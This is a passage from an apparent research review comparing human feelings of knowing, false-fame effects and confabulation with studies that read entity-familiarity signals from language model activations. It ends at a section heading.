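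To test this, Koriat showed 30 students 40 strings of four consonants, such as FKDR, for one second each. After about 18 seconds of naming ink colours, they reported as many of the letters as they could. They earned a point for each correct letter, but nothing for that string if any letter was wrong, so they had good reason not to guess. On every trial, whether or not they had recalled the string correctly, they then rated from 0 to 100 their chances of picking it out from a set of eight, and tried to do so.

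| Letters reported | Average rating | Strings recognized |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18 | 12% |
| 1 | 21 | 53% |
| 2 | 40 | 51% |
| 3 | 64 | 70% |
| 4 | 88 | 90% |

(Guessing would give 12.5%. Only 10 students contributed to the top row.)

Wrong letters raised the ratings as well. Among trials with the same number of correct letters, those with more wrong letters had higher ratings in 19 of 20 comparisons, although recognition was worse in 15 of 19. On two trials, a student reported the whole previous string by mistake. All four letters were wrong, and the average rating was 90.

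The ratings nevertheless predicted recognition fairly well, with an average gamma of 0.55 on a scale from −1 to 1. If a student recognized one string and missed another, and rated them differently, the recognized string had the higher rating about 78% of the time. The number of letters reported predicted recognition just as well, with a gamma of 0.58. Koriat explains that 89% of the reported letters were correct, so having many letters in mind was usually a sign that the student would recognize the string. The accuracy that Hart attributed to a monitor may therefore arise because what people remember is mostly right.

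If so, feelings of knowing should mislead people when a question brings more wrong information to mind than right. Koriat and Levy-Sadot give the example of Israeli participants asked which US state Yale University is in. None gave the correct answer, Connecticut, but 42% gave a wrong one, naming at least nine different states. Those who gave no answer still had unduly strong feelings of knowing. On such deceptive questions, stronger feelings of knowing can even go with worse recognition.

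Koriat's explanation is often hard to distinguish from one based on familiarity with the question. In a 1985 experiment that Koriat and Levy-Sadot describe, people had stronger feelings of knowing about a US state's capital after seeing the names of other cities in that state. Those names might have made the state more familiar or supplied candidates for the capital.

Some evidence suggests that people can sense something about an answer they can't retrieve. In *Relating familiarity-based recognition and the tip-of-the-tongue phenomenon*, Cleary showed people a list of words and then asked general-knowledge questions, some of which had answers on the list. When people couldn't answer a question, they still rated its answer as more likely to have been on the list if it had been. Familiarity with the question can't easily explain this, since people had studied only the answers. But the result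 doesn't establish that Hart's monitor exists, because recently seen words may bring more fragments to mind.

In *The Feeling of Knowing*, Koriat (2000) proposes that a feeling of knowing seems so much like direct access to memory because people notice only the feeling, not the unconscious inference from indirect signs that produced it.

### A familiar name with no facts attached

Koriat and Levy-Sadot combine the two inferential explanations in sequence. They propose that people respond first to the familiarity of the question. If it is familiar enough, people search their memory, and the feeling then also depends on what they find. The researchers tested this with general-knowledge questions that varied independently in familiarity and in how much information they tended to bring to mind. Both properties strengthened feelings of knowing, but the amount of information mattered mainly when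 the question was familiar. This pattern also appeared when people delayed their judgments, but not when they gave them immediately, as expected if the search takes time.

The explanations make different predictions about a name that someone has often seen but knows nothing about. They also differ for the opposite case, where someone has the answer in memory but meets an unfamiliar cue:

| Explanation | Familiar name, no facts in memory | Unfamiliar cue, answer in memory |
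|---|---|---|
| Direct access | Weak feeling | Strong feeling |
| Familiarity of the cue | Strong feeling | Weak feeling |
| Amount of information | Weak if nothing comes to mind, strong if wrong facts do | Strong if parts of the answer come to mind |
| Combined | Strong at first, then depends on what comes to mind | Weak, because people hardly search |

The problem 25 × 39 is the closest experimental match to the familiar name. People had seen its parts many times and had no stored answer, but often judged at first that they knew it. This counts against direct access as an explanation of quick judgments. It is less clear what should happen after a longer search, because names usually bring something to mind. A surname may suggest a nationality or remind people of somebody else who shares it. If Koriat is right that even wrong fragments add to the feeling of knowing, these associations could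 keep the feeling strong even though the person knows nothing about the bearer of the name.

### "Don't know" answers and how long people search

People can often say immediately that they don't know something, such as the name of an unfamiliar town's mayor. In 1981, Sam Glucksberg and Michael McCloskey proposed a two-stage model of how people reach this answer. In their model, people first search quickly for anything relevant to the question. If they find nothing, they say "don't know" straight away. Otherwise, they examine what they found more closely, and say "don't know" only after seeing that it doesn't contain the answer.

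The model implies that relevant knowledge can make people slower to admit that they don't know. In support of this, Koriat and Levy-Sadot report that when researchers made questions more familiar without supplying the answers, people took longer to say "don't know" and more often wrongly claimed to know. This is a human version of claim B, and it resembles what Lindsey and colleagues propose for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

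Feelings of knowing also seem to affect how long people keep searching. Callaway, Griffiths and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Metacognitive Control of Memory Recall*, model recall as gradual progress towards a threshold. Progress, z, changes at each time step by a random amount, x, whose average, v, is the strength of the memory:

z(t) = z(t − 1) + x, where x has mean v and variance σₓ²

A person recalls the word when z reaches the threshold, which Callaway and colleagues set at 1. The person doesn't know v, but can estimate it from the progress so far and the time taken:

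estimate of v = (z/σₓ² + μ₀/σ₀²) / (t/σₓ² + 1/σ₀²)

Here μ₀ and σ₀² are the mean and variance of the memory strengths that the person expects before starting. If those expectations are vague, the estimate is close to z/t, the average rate of progress. This estimate is the model's version of a feeling of knowing. The person keeps searching as long as the chance of success is worth the extra time.

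With the values that best fitted the first experiment (σₓ = 0.139, σ₀ = 0.186, μ₀ = −0.002 and steps of a tenth of a second), someone who gets 30% of the way to recall in one second would estimate their rate of progress, v, at 0.028 per step. At that rate, they need another two and a half seconds. Someone who has made no progress after one second would estimate v at about zero and has little reason to continue. The model therefore predicts that people recall strong memories faster but take longer to give up on them when recall fails.

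Callaway and colleagues showed people 40 pictures, each paired with a word, for two seconds each. They tested people twice on each pair, then ran a final test in which people earned three cents for a correct word and lost one cent for a wrong one. People could skip a picture without penalty, and the faster they responded, the more they earned. When they skipped a picture, they rated from 1 to 5 how strongly they felt they knew the word.

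The 506 people in the analysis searched about 0.39 seconds longer before skipping for each extra point of this rating. The two earlier tests help to rule out the possibility that people concluded they must know a word because they had searched for it for a long time. People took about 0.4 seconds longer to give up on words they had recalled in both tests than on words they had recalled in neither, and a long search in the final test can't have caused their earlier success. A version of the model that gave up at random times couldn't reproduce this result. However, strong feelings were rare among the skipped words, 82% of which got the lowest rating.

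In a second experiment, people saw two cues and could recall the word for either one. They prioritized the stronger memory, again as the model predicts. Callaway and colleagues take no position on what people monitor to do this. Their model assumes for simplicity that people observe their own progress directly, but the researchers stress that this isn't a claim about how the mind works.

Nelson and colleagues found that people with stronger feelings of knowing searched longer before leaving a question blank, but this relationship disappeared or reversed when people guessed wrong. One possible explanation is that a wrong answer ends the search, however strong the feeling of knowing. If so, the feeling helps people only when no plausible wrong answer comes to mind first, which is relevant to the errors people make when a cue is familiar.

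### Tip-of-the-tongue states

Sometimes the feeling of knowing is so strong that the word seems about to come to mind. Roger Brown and David McNeill studied this tip-of-the-tongue state in 1966 by giving people definitions of uncommon words. People in this state can often report parts of the word they are looking for, such as its first letter. At the end of each trial, Brown and McNeill revealed the intended word and asked people whether it was the one they had been seeking. If it wasn't, they asked what that word was and checked the reported letters against it. This avoids the problem with Andorra and Liechtenstein. The check matters because Koriat and Israel Lieblich later found that the accuracy of people's partial information differed markedly depending on whether they were looking for the intended word or another one.

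Deborah Burke and her colleagues proposed the transmission-deficit account in 1991. It treats a word's meaning and its sound as separate but connected items in memory. In a tip-of-the-tongue state, the meaning is available, but the connection is too weak to bring up the full sound. That would explain why people can describe a thing precisely but not name it. A competing idea is that similar words come to mind and block the right one.

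If the connection to a word's sound is weak, supplying part of that sound should help people recall the word, and it does. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (Sok, Yeom and colleagues, 2026), which adapts the method to language models, reports that experiments from the 1990s onwards found a word's first sound to be the most effective partial cue. One sound can't teach people a word they don't know, so those who then produce the word must have had it in memory. But someone choosing between two candidate words could also use the sound to eliminate one, even if neither connection was weak. The experiments are therefore stronger evidence that the word was in memory than that a weak connection was the problem.

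A tip-of-the-tongue state does not by itself prove that the correct answer is in memory. In 1998, Bennett Schwartz reported that people also experience these states for questions that have no answer, so they can't have been detecting the correct answer in those cases. Defenders of direct access could reply that people were looking for some other real word that they thought would fit, as Brown and McNeill's participants sometimes were. But then the state shows only that they had some word in memory, not that they knew the answer.

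Koriat's explanation can account for such states, since a question without an answer can still bring a lot of information to mind. Schwartz had already found some support for it in a 1997 experiment with Steven Smith. Koriat and Levy-Sadot describe the experiment, in which people learned about imaginary animals and then tried to recall their names. People reported more tip-of-the-tongue states for animals they had also seen pictured, but extra facts about an animal's diet and size made no difference, so the amount of information can't be the only factor. Koriat and Lieblich had also found that some definitions reliably produce the state, including definitions that many similar words roughly fit.

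A tip-of-the-tongue state is some evidence that people know a word, because they are more likely to recall it when they get further information. But the best evidence is that they later produce the word. The same standard applies to claim D, that some failures are failures of access rather than storage. Neither a person's conviction that they know an answer nor a model's signal that a name is familiar can establish that the fact is stored.

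## Answers based on familiarity in healthy people and in patients

Claim C holds for humans only if familiarity sometimes leads people to give a wrong answer and believe it. A strong feeling of knowing makes people search their memory for longer, but that doesn't mean they will make this kind of error. Some of the clearest evidence that familiarity can cause it comes from experiments in which people mistook ordinary names for famous ones.

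### False fame

In *Becoming Famous Overnight*, Jacoby, Brown and colleagues (1989) had students read aloud 40 names of non-famous people, such as Sebastian Weisdorf, which the researchers had collected from a telephone book and from among their acquaintances. Half of the names appeared once and half appeared four times. Twelve students took a fame test immediately afterward, and another 12 took it the next day. The test mixed the 40 names with 20 new non-famous names and 60 names of moderately famous people, such as the runner Roger Bannister and the architect Christopher Wren. Before the test, the researchers reminded the students that none of the names they had read aloud was famous.

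The students called these percentages of the names famous:

| Time of test | Famous names | New non-famous names | Non-famous, read once | Non-famous, read four times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 64% | 21% | 12% | 3% |
| Next day | 55% | 8% | 16% | 8% |

The students tested on the second day were more cautious about every name they hadn't read before, so the fair comparison is within each row. Immediately after reading a name once, students were less likely to call it famous than they were to call a new name famous, but a day later they were twice as likely to. The effect is small in absolute terms, since 16% of 20 names is about three per student.

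Reading a name in the first list makes it more familiar, which is a reason to call it famous on the test. But a student who recollects reading it there knows that it isn't famous. After a day, the students had apparently lost much of their recollection of the list while the names still seemed familiar. Jacoby later built the exclusion test on the same principle: if recollection can push the answer only one way, any increase in the other direction must come from familiarity.

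The non-famous names that students had read four times were presumably the most familiar. Yet on the second day, students mistook only half as many of them for famous names as they did names they had read once, probably because they could still recollect reading the repeated names. So the most familiar names don't necessarily produce the most errors, because whatever makes a name familiar may also help people remember where they saw it.

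The delay may not be essential. *False fame effects emerge following an internal context shift and are abolished* (Buchli, 2019) found that the error also appears when people shift mental context after reading the names, and disappears when they return to the original context.

### Checking where the familiarity came from

Jacoby, Woloshyn and Kelley (1989), in *Becoming Famous Without Being Recognized*, replaced the delay with distraction. Some students had to listen to a stream of digits for runs of three odd numbers, either while they read the non-famous names or while they took the fame test. These were two separate experiments, with 40 and 32 students, and each had its own undistracted group:

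| Condition | Famous names | New non-famous names | Non-famous names read earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment: no distraction | 62% | 31% | 19% |
| First experiment: distraction while reading | 49% | 17% | 27% |
| Second experiment: no distraction | 54% | 18% | 13% |
| Second experiment: distraction during the fame test | 49% | 14% | 28% |

In both experiments, undistracted students were less likely to call a name famous if they had read it earlier, while distracted students were more likely to.

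Distraction while reading greatly impaired the students' memory for the list. On a later recognition test, undistracted students picked out 63% of the names they had read, and distracted students only 30%. Jacoby and colleagues used these figures to estimate how often students called a name famous when they didn't recognize it from the list. If students never call a recognized name famous, then

rate for unrecognized names = rate for all names read / share of them not recognized

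For undistracted students this gives 0.19 / 0.37, or 51%, and for distracted students 0.27 / 0.70, or 39%. The corresponding figures for new names are 31% and 19%. Reading a name therefore added 20 percentage points in both groups, which suggests that distraction affected the students' ability to discount familiarity but not familiarity itself. The estimate depends on students using recognition as much in the fame test as in the recognition test. Yonelinas's experiments with other methods, however, suggest that distraction during study weakens familiarity a little.

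The second experiment is more informative about claim C. All of its students had read the names with full attention, so they should have remembered the list equally well and differed only in whether they could consult those memories during the test. A listening task that kept some of them from doing so raised errors from 13% to 28%. The researchers excluded 11 students who did badly at the listening task, and these students' fame judgments resembled those of the undistracted group. Perhaps they couldn't stop checking the names against the list. Jacoby tried the task himself and reported the same difficulty.

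People don't always check why a name seems familiar, even when they can. In another experiment in *Becoming Famous Overnight*, students read 150 non-famous names and took the fame test immediately. Those who judged only fame called 38% of the names they had read famous, against 32% of the new ones. A second group also had to say, after each fame judgment, whether the name came from the list. They called 20% of the names they had read famous, and 23% of the new ones. The second group had no better memory of the list, but the extra question gave them a reason to consult it. Jacoby and colleagues conclude that using a memory and recollecting its source are separate acts, and that people often use a memory without recollecting where it came from.

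A student could also have avoided the error by calling a name famous only after recalling what the person had done. The researchers discouraged this by choosing people whose names students would recognize but whose achievements most of them couldn't specify, and by telling the students that they wouldn't have to explain anyone's fame. This makes the task a good test of familiarity without attribute recall. It is a weaker test of confabulation because the students never had to say what Sebastian Weisdorf was famous for, and they couldn't decline to answer, since they had to press "famous" or "nonfamous" for every name.

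The judgment also depends on more than familiarity. Banaji used the same procedure with men's and women's names and a delay of one or two days. People set a lower bar for calling a familiar name famous if it was a man's. They seem to combine the feeling of familiarity with their assumptions about who is likely to be famous.

### Invented details

To show that familiarity produces invented content, researchers have to ask for details. In *Can cue familiarity during recall failure prompt illusory recollective experience?* (Huebert, McNeely-White and Cleary, 2022), people studied words such as PITCHFORK and PATCHWORK, each with an arrow that pointed left or right. The test cues were nonsense words such as POTCHBORK, some of which resembled several studied words. When people couldn't recall a studied word, cues that resembled more of the studied words felt more familiar. These cues also made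 people more confident that they knew which way the arrow had pointed, although their answers were close to chance. Two further experiments, with background colours and musical tones instead of arrows, had the same result.

This is an illusion of recollection, since people felt they knew a detail of the original episode but didn't. *Tulving's (1989) Doctrine of Concordance Revisited* (Schwartz and Cleary, 2025) describes a similar illusion in people who toured virtual scenes, some of which shared a layout with a place they had visited earlier. Those who experienced déjà vu but couldn't recall the earlier place often felt they knew which way the tour would turn next, but their predictions were no better than chance. In a later experiment, people who experienced déjà vu tended to think, after seeing the turn, that it had gone the way they expected.

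Schwartz and Cleary discuss one proposed explanation, that strong familiarity turns a person's attention from their surroundings to a search of memory. If so, familiarity could cause wrong answers indirectly, because the search brings up fragments, some from the wrong place, and people mistake these for the detail they want.

Other experiments are closer to claim C because they allowed people to leave the answer blank. Carlaw, Huebert and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting a familiar person behind the surgical mask*, showed people celebrities and strangers in hoods, with either a surgical mask or sunglasses over part of the face. Celebrities whom people couldn't identify still seemed more familiar than strangers. The researchers asked participants to type a name or, failing that, any other information about the person, such as a film they had starred in, and to leave the box empty if they could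 think of nothing. According to Carlaw (2026), in *The Positivity Bias and Perceived Familiarity*, those who failed to identify a celebrity were more likely to type something wrong than to type nothing.

This is probably the closest match in these experiments to a language model that recognizes a name and then gets the person's work wrong. Participants were asked factual questions about familiar people and could decline to answer. But the instructions encouraged them to write down whatever came to mind. Some participants may also have mistaken the masked face for a different celebrity and reported correct facts about that person. Those errors would come from misidentifying the face rather than from failing to recall facts about someone they had recognized.

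Carlaw tested unknown faces in two further experiments. In the first, 56 people saw 30 masked faces, each against a background scene. They then saw 68 unmasked faces, 60 of which were new. They rated each face's familiarity from 0 to 10 and typed the scene in which they recalled seeing it, or left the box blank if they couldn't recall one. Any scene they gave for a new face was false.

People gave a scene for about 14% of the new faces. They did so for 19% of the quarter of faces that seemed most familiar on average, compared with 10% or 11% of the least familiar quarter, depending on whether the face was smiling. False recollection was therefore more common for faces that seemed more familiar, but people still left the box blank for about four in five of the faces in the top quarter. Nine of the 56 people never gave a scene. The top quarter had an average familiarity rating of only about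 4 out of 10, so the experiment can't show what people would do with a face that seemed very familiar.

It also doesn't establish that familiarity caused the false recollections. A new face that resembled one of the masked faces might have seemed familiar and, separately, reminded people of that face's scene. Carlaw had expected smiling faces to seem more familiar than neutral ones, which would have allowed a causal test, but they didn't. In the second experiment, 54 other people rated how curious they were about each person instead of how familiar the face was, and false recollections no longer differed significantly between the four groups of faces. Asking people to rate a face's familiarity may prompt them to find a reason for it.

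### Claiming to know things that don't exist

Overclaiming experiments rule out the possibility that people are remembering something real but misplacing it. Delroy Paulhus and colleagues introduced the method in *The Over-Claiming Technique* (2003), asking people how familiar they were with 150 names, events and terms, a fifth of them invented. Someone who claims to know the invented "plates of parallax" can't have learned about them anywhere. To separate people's knowledge from their general readiness to claim it, the researchers compared claims about real and invented items, much as a recognition test compares responses to old and new words.

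In *When Knowledge Knows No Bounds* (2015), Stav Atir, Emily Rosenzweig and David Dunning asked people how much they knew about 15 financial terms, including three invented ones such as "pre-rated stocks". People who considered themselves knowledgeable about finance claimed more knowledge of the invented terms, even after the researchers controlled for their actual knowledge. In another experiment, people who saw themselves as experts still overclaimed more when the researchers warned participants that some of the terms didn't exist. People who had just taken an easy geography quiz, which made them feel more knowledgeable, also claimed to know more about invented places than people who had taken a hard quiz.

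The invented terms were made of familiar parts. "Pre-rated" and "stocks" are both ordinary financial language, so the term may seem familiar in the way that 25 × 39 did to people who had practised 25 + 39. The quiz can't have worked like this, because it changed what people thought of their own knowledge and not the names of the places. Its effect suggests that people also infer that they must know a term because they believe they know the subject. These claims aren't confabulation in the full sense, since a person who rates "pre-rated stocks" as fairly familiar hasn't said what they are. Paulhus and colleagues treat overclaiming partly as self-enhancement, so some people may simply want to look well informed.

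### Familiarity before facts in person recognition

Psychologists who study face recognition have a more detailed account of how someone can recognize a person without knowing anything about them. In 1985 Andy Young, Dennis Hay and Andrew Ellis asked 22 people to keep diaries of their errors in recognizing others. In many of the roughly one thousand incidents recorded, a person seemed familiar but the diarist couldn't say why. In others, the diarist knew the person's occupation but not their name. Nobody reported recalling a person's name but nothing else about them.

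In *Understanding face recognition* (1986), Vicki Bruce and Young proposed a sequence of stages to explain such errors. A viewer first builds a description of the face. This activates a face recognition unit, a stored record of one known face, and the closer the match, the stronger the signal that the face is familiar. The unit then gives access to a person identity node, which holds facts such as the person's occupation. The name comes last. If the process stops once the recognition unit is activated, the viewer, like Mandler's passenger, finds the face familiar but knows nothing else about the person.

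In 1990 Mike Burton, Bruce and Robert Johnston turned the account into a computer model and moved the facts out of the identity nodes into separate units. Each identity node in their version represents one person. The person's face or name can activate the node, which then passes activation to the units for facts such as "politician" or "British". The model classifies a person as familiar when the activation of the identity node crosses a threshold. Because activation can reach the facts only through this node, familiarity normally comes before the retrieval of facts.

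A simplified version of the arithmetic shows how the two can come apart. Suppose an identity node has activation p, and a link of strength w connects it to a fact. The activation of the fact, a, grows with the input it receives and decays at rate d:

change in a = wp(1 − a) − da

The activation settles where growth and decay balance, at

a = wp / (wp + d)

Let p be 0.7, let d be 0.1, and let the threshold for both familiarity and recall be 0.3. With a link of strength 0.1, the fact settles at 0.41, so the model finds the person familiar and retrieves the fact. If damage reduces the link to 0.01, the fact settles at 0.07 and the model can't retrieve it. The person remains familiar, since p is still 0.7. (The full model also has activation flowing back from the facts to the node, and competition between units of the same kind.)

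This arithmetic does not produce wrong facts. When the link is weak, the correct fact stays below the threshold and the model gives no answer. To produce an invented answer, the model would also need competing facts that other people activate, and a rule for reporting the most active fact even when its activation is low. The models of person recognition therefore account for familiarity without facts, which is only half of claim C, and do not settle the other half.

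### Patient ME

In 1991, Edward de Haan, Young and Freda Newcombe described ME, a patient with a severe memory impairment whose condition resembles the damaged link. She could tell famous faces and names from unfamiliar ones, but often couldn't say who the famous people were. She could also match faces to the right names even when she could give no information about the person.

These results fit Burton's version of the model better than the original. ME's problem affected both faces and names, as one would expect if both lead to the same identity node and the damage lies beyond it. The node would still connect a face to its name, so ME should still be able to match them.

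ME is also closer to the language-model case than patients who have trouble with word lists, because she lost access to facts about people rather than details of an experiment. However, a single weakened memory process could also explain her results if the tasks she could still do were the easier ones. The reverse pattern, in which someone recalls facts about a person without finding them familiar, would be stronger evidence for two processes. But it is unlikely under both models when someone starts from a face or a name, because in both models facts come after familiarity.

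ME's case is known for missing answers rather than invented ones. She seems to have been repeatedly in the position of the passenger on the bus, but to have had no general tendency to supply false occupations. This matters for claim C because if familiarity without facts were enough to produce confabulation, ME should have confabulated strikingly often. However, a study designed to find out what a patient can still retrieve isn't a sensitive test of how often she would guess if pressed, and one patient can't settle the question.

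### Confabulation after brain damage

Some patients with memory impairments do invent answers. Such confabulation often follows the rupture of an artery that supplies part of the frontal lobes, or Korsakoff's syndrome, which results from a lack of vitamin B1 and usually accompanies alcoholism. A patient who has been in hospital for weeks may describe attending a business meeting that morning. Some patients confabulate only when questioned, while others do so unprompted and may act on what they say, for example by trying to leave for a meeting.

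Gianfranco Dalla Barba developed a battery of questions to measure this, covering patients' personal past, general knowledge, sense of time and place, and plans. It also tests whether a person will abstain, using questions that healthy people normally answer with "I don't know", such as what they did on a particular day many years ago. In *Do you remember what you did on March 13, 1985?* (2009), Dalla Barba and Caroline Decaix described LM, a patient with Korsakoff's syndrome who consistently answered such questions about his past with invented memories.

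There is no obvious reason why the date in the title should have seemed special to LM, so his answers suggest that people can confabulate without a strongly familiar cue. But his answers aren't typical of confabulating patients. In 1996 Armin Schnider and colleagues asked patients who confabulate spontaneously about things that don't exist, to test whether such patients simply fill gaps in memory. They found little sign that these patients were especially prone to invent answers. Confabulation seems to depend more on what a question brings to mind than on a general unwillingness to say "I don't know".

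In *Mechanisms of spontaneous confabulations* (2006), Asaf Gilboa and colleagues compared patients who confabulated after a ruptured aneurysm with patients who had the same kind of rupture but didn't confabulate. They proposed that questions often bring up irrelevant or mistaken memories in healthy people too, but that healthy people reject most of them using two checks. The first is a quick, intuitive "feeling of rightness" about whether a memory fits the question. The second is a slower, deliberate comparison with other things they know. Confabulating patients fail to reject memories that don't fit. These patients also made errors when they retold fairy tales and Bible stories, so the problem isn't confined to memories of their own lives.

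The feeling of rightness is about the answer, whereas the familiarity in claim C is about the name in the question. A name can be familiar while every candidate answer feels wrong, and people should then say they don't know. Confabulation requires a wrong answer to pass the check. A familiar name may make this more likely by prompting a longer search that turns up more candidates, but it doesn't determine whether any of them passes.

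Moulin (2023) studied another group of patients, those with recollective confabulation, who constantly feel that they have already lived through what is happening to them. They often have dementia. They may refuse to watch television because they think every programme is a repeat, and they tend to justify the feeling with invented details of the earlier occasion. Moulin stresses that, unlike ordinary déjà vu, the experience isn't brief and the patients don't realize that the familiarity is false. According to Carlaw, Moulin suggests that the impulse to explain a feeling of familiarity is normal and that the illness exaggerates it.

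Healthy people with déjà vu can have a strong sense of familiarity and still know that they haven't lived through the event before. This favours the view that confabulation needs a failure of checking as well as familiarity. The comparison with patients is imperfect, though, because their familiarity is more persistent and may also be stronger. The false-fame experiment with distraction during the test is better controlled. Both groups had read the same names under the same conditions, and the errors appeared when one group could no longer check where the familiarity came from. ME had strong familiarity and was missing facts, but seems not to have invented any.

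Familiarity alone is therefore unlikely to produce confabulation in humans, and LM's case suggests that a strongly familiar cue isn't always necessary either. Claim C remains plausible in a weaker form, in which familiarity makes people more likely to attempt an answer and poor checking lets a wrong one through. A direct test would be to ask patients who confabulate, and patients like ME who apparently don't, about familiar and unfamiliar people whose occupations they can't recall. If the weaker claim is right, the confabulating patients should invent more occupations than the others, and the difference should be larger for familiar people.

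## Reading entity familiarity from a model's activations

Patient ME could tell famous names from unfamiliar ones but often couldn't say who the famous people were. Claim A is that a language model can be in a similar state, where its activations mark a name as known but it gets the entity's attributes wrong. Researchers can look for such cases without interfering with the model. They record its activations while it processes a name, ask it about that name, and compare its answers with the activations. A signal that is high only when the answers are right wouldn't support the claim, because it might only measure what the model can recall.

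### Latents for known and unknown names

Ferrando and colleagues took the names of basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata and had two Gemma 2 models complete sentences such as "The movie 12 Angry Men was directed by". They recorded the activations at the last token of each name and used sparse autoencoders to break them down into latents. A latent is active if its value is above zero. To find the latents that respond to known names, they gave each one a separation score:

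separation score = share of known names on which it is active − share of unknown names on which it is active

For latents that respond to unknown names, they reversed the subtraction. A latent that is active on 80% of the known names and 10% of the unknown ones would have a separation score of 0.7. An on/off signal with separation score s has an AUROC of (1 + s)/2, so this latent's would be 0.85.

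The best scores rise through the early layers, peak around layer 9 and then stay roughly level. A latent may separate known from unknown cities but not songs, so the researchers ranked latents by their lowest score across the four types of entity. They also excluded latents active on more than 2% of randomly chosen tokens. In the smaller model, with about two billion parameters, this left a known-entity latent in layer 13 and an unknown-entity latent in layer 15. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, reproduced the separation in the chat version of that model, but they dispute how much the model uses these latents when it declines to answer.

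The unknown-entity latent responds to "Michael Joordan", "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine", even though most of each name should be familiar. By contrast, people who had practised 25 + 39 tended to think they knew 25 × 39, because they had seen its parts before. These few chosen examples suggest that the latent responds to more than the separate words in a name, but they can't show that it always ignores familiar parts.

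Ferrando and colleagues also tested the titles of 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. The unknown-entity latents activated more often on these titles, and the known-entity latents less often. This is a helpful check because the titles are real, so they should look no stranger than other song titles. Some may still have matched phrases in the training data.

These results show that the latents correlate with knowledge, but they don't isolate names that a model recognizes without knowing their attributes, because the labelling rule counts a name as known only if the model got at least two attributes right and as unknown only if it got none.

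The rule may even have made a pure familiarity signal harder to find. It puts familiar names that the model recalls no facts about in the unknown group, so a latent that responded to them would get a lower separation score. If there were many such names, the procedure would favour latents that track recall over latents that track familiarity. The latents might still reflect familiarity, since a model usually knows more about names it has seen more often, but this design can't separate familiarity from recall.

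### Estimating knowledge from a name

An earlier study had treated a model's knowledge of an entity as a matter of degree. Gottesman and Geva (2024), in *Estimating Knowledge in Large Language Models Without Generating a Single Token*, trained a probe to predict how many questions about an entity a model would answer correctly, using only the model's activations at the entity's name. They put each name in a neutral phrase ("This document describes Napoleon") and averaged the activations at its last token over three layers, about three-quarters of the way through the model. If z is the resulting vector and θ a vector of learned weights, the probe's estimate is

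estimated accuracy = σ(θ · z)

where σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1.

The data covered 3,472 entities, with about five questions each. On entities the probe hadn't seen in training, the predictions of its best versions had correlations of 0.58 to 0.68 with the accuracy of the six models tested. The number of views of an entity's Wikipedia page had correlations of only 0.25 to 0.32. A model's activations at an entity's name therefore predict the model's accuracy on questions about that entity better than the entity's popularity does.

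Gottesman and Geva trained the probe to predict accuracy, so its score estimates attribute recall, and its correlation with accuracy is not evidence for claim A. In a more relevant experiment, they trained Meta's Llama 2 7B separately on Wikipedia paragraphs about each of 20 subjects. On average, the model's accuracy on the chosen subject rose by 0.16 and the probe's score rose by 0.18. Accuracy on other entities fell, as often happens when a model learns something new, but the probe's scores for them stayed roughly constant.

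The researchers looked more closely at 85 of these other entities, picking ones whose probe scores hadn't fallen. The model's average accuracy on them had dropped from 0.50 to 0.24, while the probe's score had gone from 0.46 to 0.49. Because of how the entities were picked, this gap is larger than it would be in a random sample. Even so, for these entities, a signal at the name stayed high after the model had stopped giving many of the right answers.

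It also resembles the damaged link in Burton's model of person recognition, in which a person stays familiar although activation no longer reaches the facts about them. But when Gottesman and Geva copied the name's activations from an intermediate layer directly into the second-to-last layer, skipping the layers between, accuracy returned almost to its original level. The name's activations still contained the facts, and later layers had failed to extract them. The probe may therefore have been reading those facts, or some sign of how many there were, rather than a separate signal that the name was familiar. The experiment shows that a knowledge signal can remain when recall fails, which is a weaker finding than recognition without stored attributes would be.

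### Famous, obscure and invented names

Another approach is to choose names by how well known they are, instead of by what a model gets right. In *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, Brzezinka (2026) did this with four sizes of Bielik, a family of Polish language models. Each domain (athletes, cities, writers and musicians) had 42 famous names, 42 obscure but real ones and 42 invented ones that would pass as Polish. The models had to say in one sentence who or what each name referred to.

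Brzezinka's main measure needs no training. The idea behind it is that retrieving something about a familiar name might concentrate activity in fewer neurons than processing an unfamiliar one. If aᵢ is the activation of neuron i in one layer's MLP, that neuron's share of the activity is

pᵢ = aᵢ² / (a₁² + a₂² + ... + aₙ²)

and the concentration of the activity is

IPR = p₁² + p₂² + ... + pₙ²

IPR stands for inverse participation ratio. If four neurons all have an activation of 1, each has a quarter of the activity and the ratio is 0.25. If one has an activation of 3 and the others stay at 1, the ratio rises to 0.58. Brzezinka also measured the spread of the activity with entropy, and used whichever measure worked better. Brzezinka took the readings from the last token of the question, a little after the name, to reduce the influence of the name's spelling.

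In every domain and at every model size, these measures separated famous from invented names with an AUROC between 0.95 and 1.00. A trained probe reached 0.99 to 1.00. The table gives the figures for athletes, the only domain in which Brzezinka also tested the models' answers. A name counts as fully correct if all five sampled answers were correct, according to either a strict or a more lenient judge (in both cases another language model, Claude Opus 4.8).

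| Model size | Famous vs invented | Famous vs obscure | Obscure vs invented | Famous athletes fully correct (strict) | Famous athletes fully correct (lenient) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.70 | 0 of 42 | 6 of 42 |
| 4.5 billion | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.74 | 2 of 42 | 16 of 42 |
| 7 billion | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.82 | 10 of 42 | 24 of 42 |
| 11 billion | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 19 of 42 | 33 of 42 |

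The smallest model's activations separate famous athletes from invented ones almost perfectly, yet the model got none of the famous athletes fully right. This is weaker support for claim A than it first appears, because the strict count is a poor measure of whether the model recalled anything. The small models mostly identified the athlete correctly and then added an invented achievement, such as a world title for the footballer Robert Lewandowski. A model that can say who Lewandowski is has recalled an attribute, whereas the passenger can't place the man on the bus at all.

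Requiring all five answers to be correct also makes the count very low. A model that got each answer right with an independent probability of 0.8 would pass on only about a third of the names (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). The strict judge sometimes failed answers because they had hit a length limit. The lenient count avoids some of these problems, and by that standard even the smallest model was fully correct on six athletes.

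A single strength of memory could determine both the familiarity signal and factual reliability. Brzezinka rules this out because the signal is already at its maximum in the smallest model, while reliability rises steeply with size. But if separating famous from invented names takes only a little of that strength, the signal would reach its ceiling early and the number of correct answers would keep rising. Brzezinka accepts that these names are easy to separate and that a ceiling could hide further growth. In two models from Google's Gemma 4 family, where the signal was below its ceiling, it rose with size (from an average AUROC of 0.83 to 0.91), and so did the number of famous athletes the models got fully right (from 3 to 7), as would happen if a single strength determined both.

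### Obscure names against invented ones

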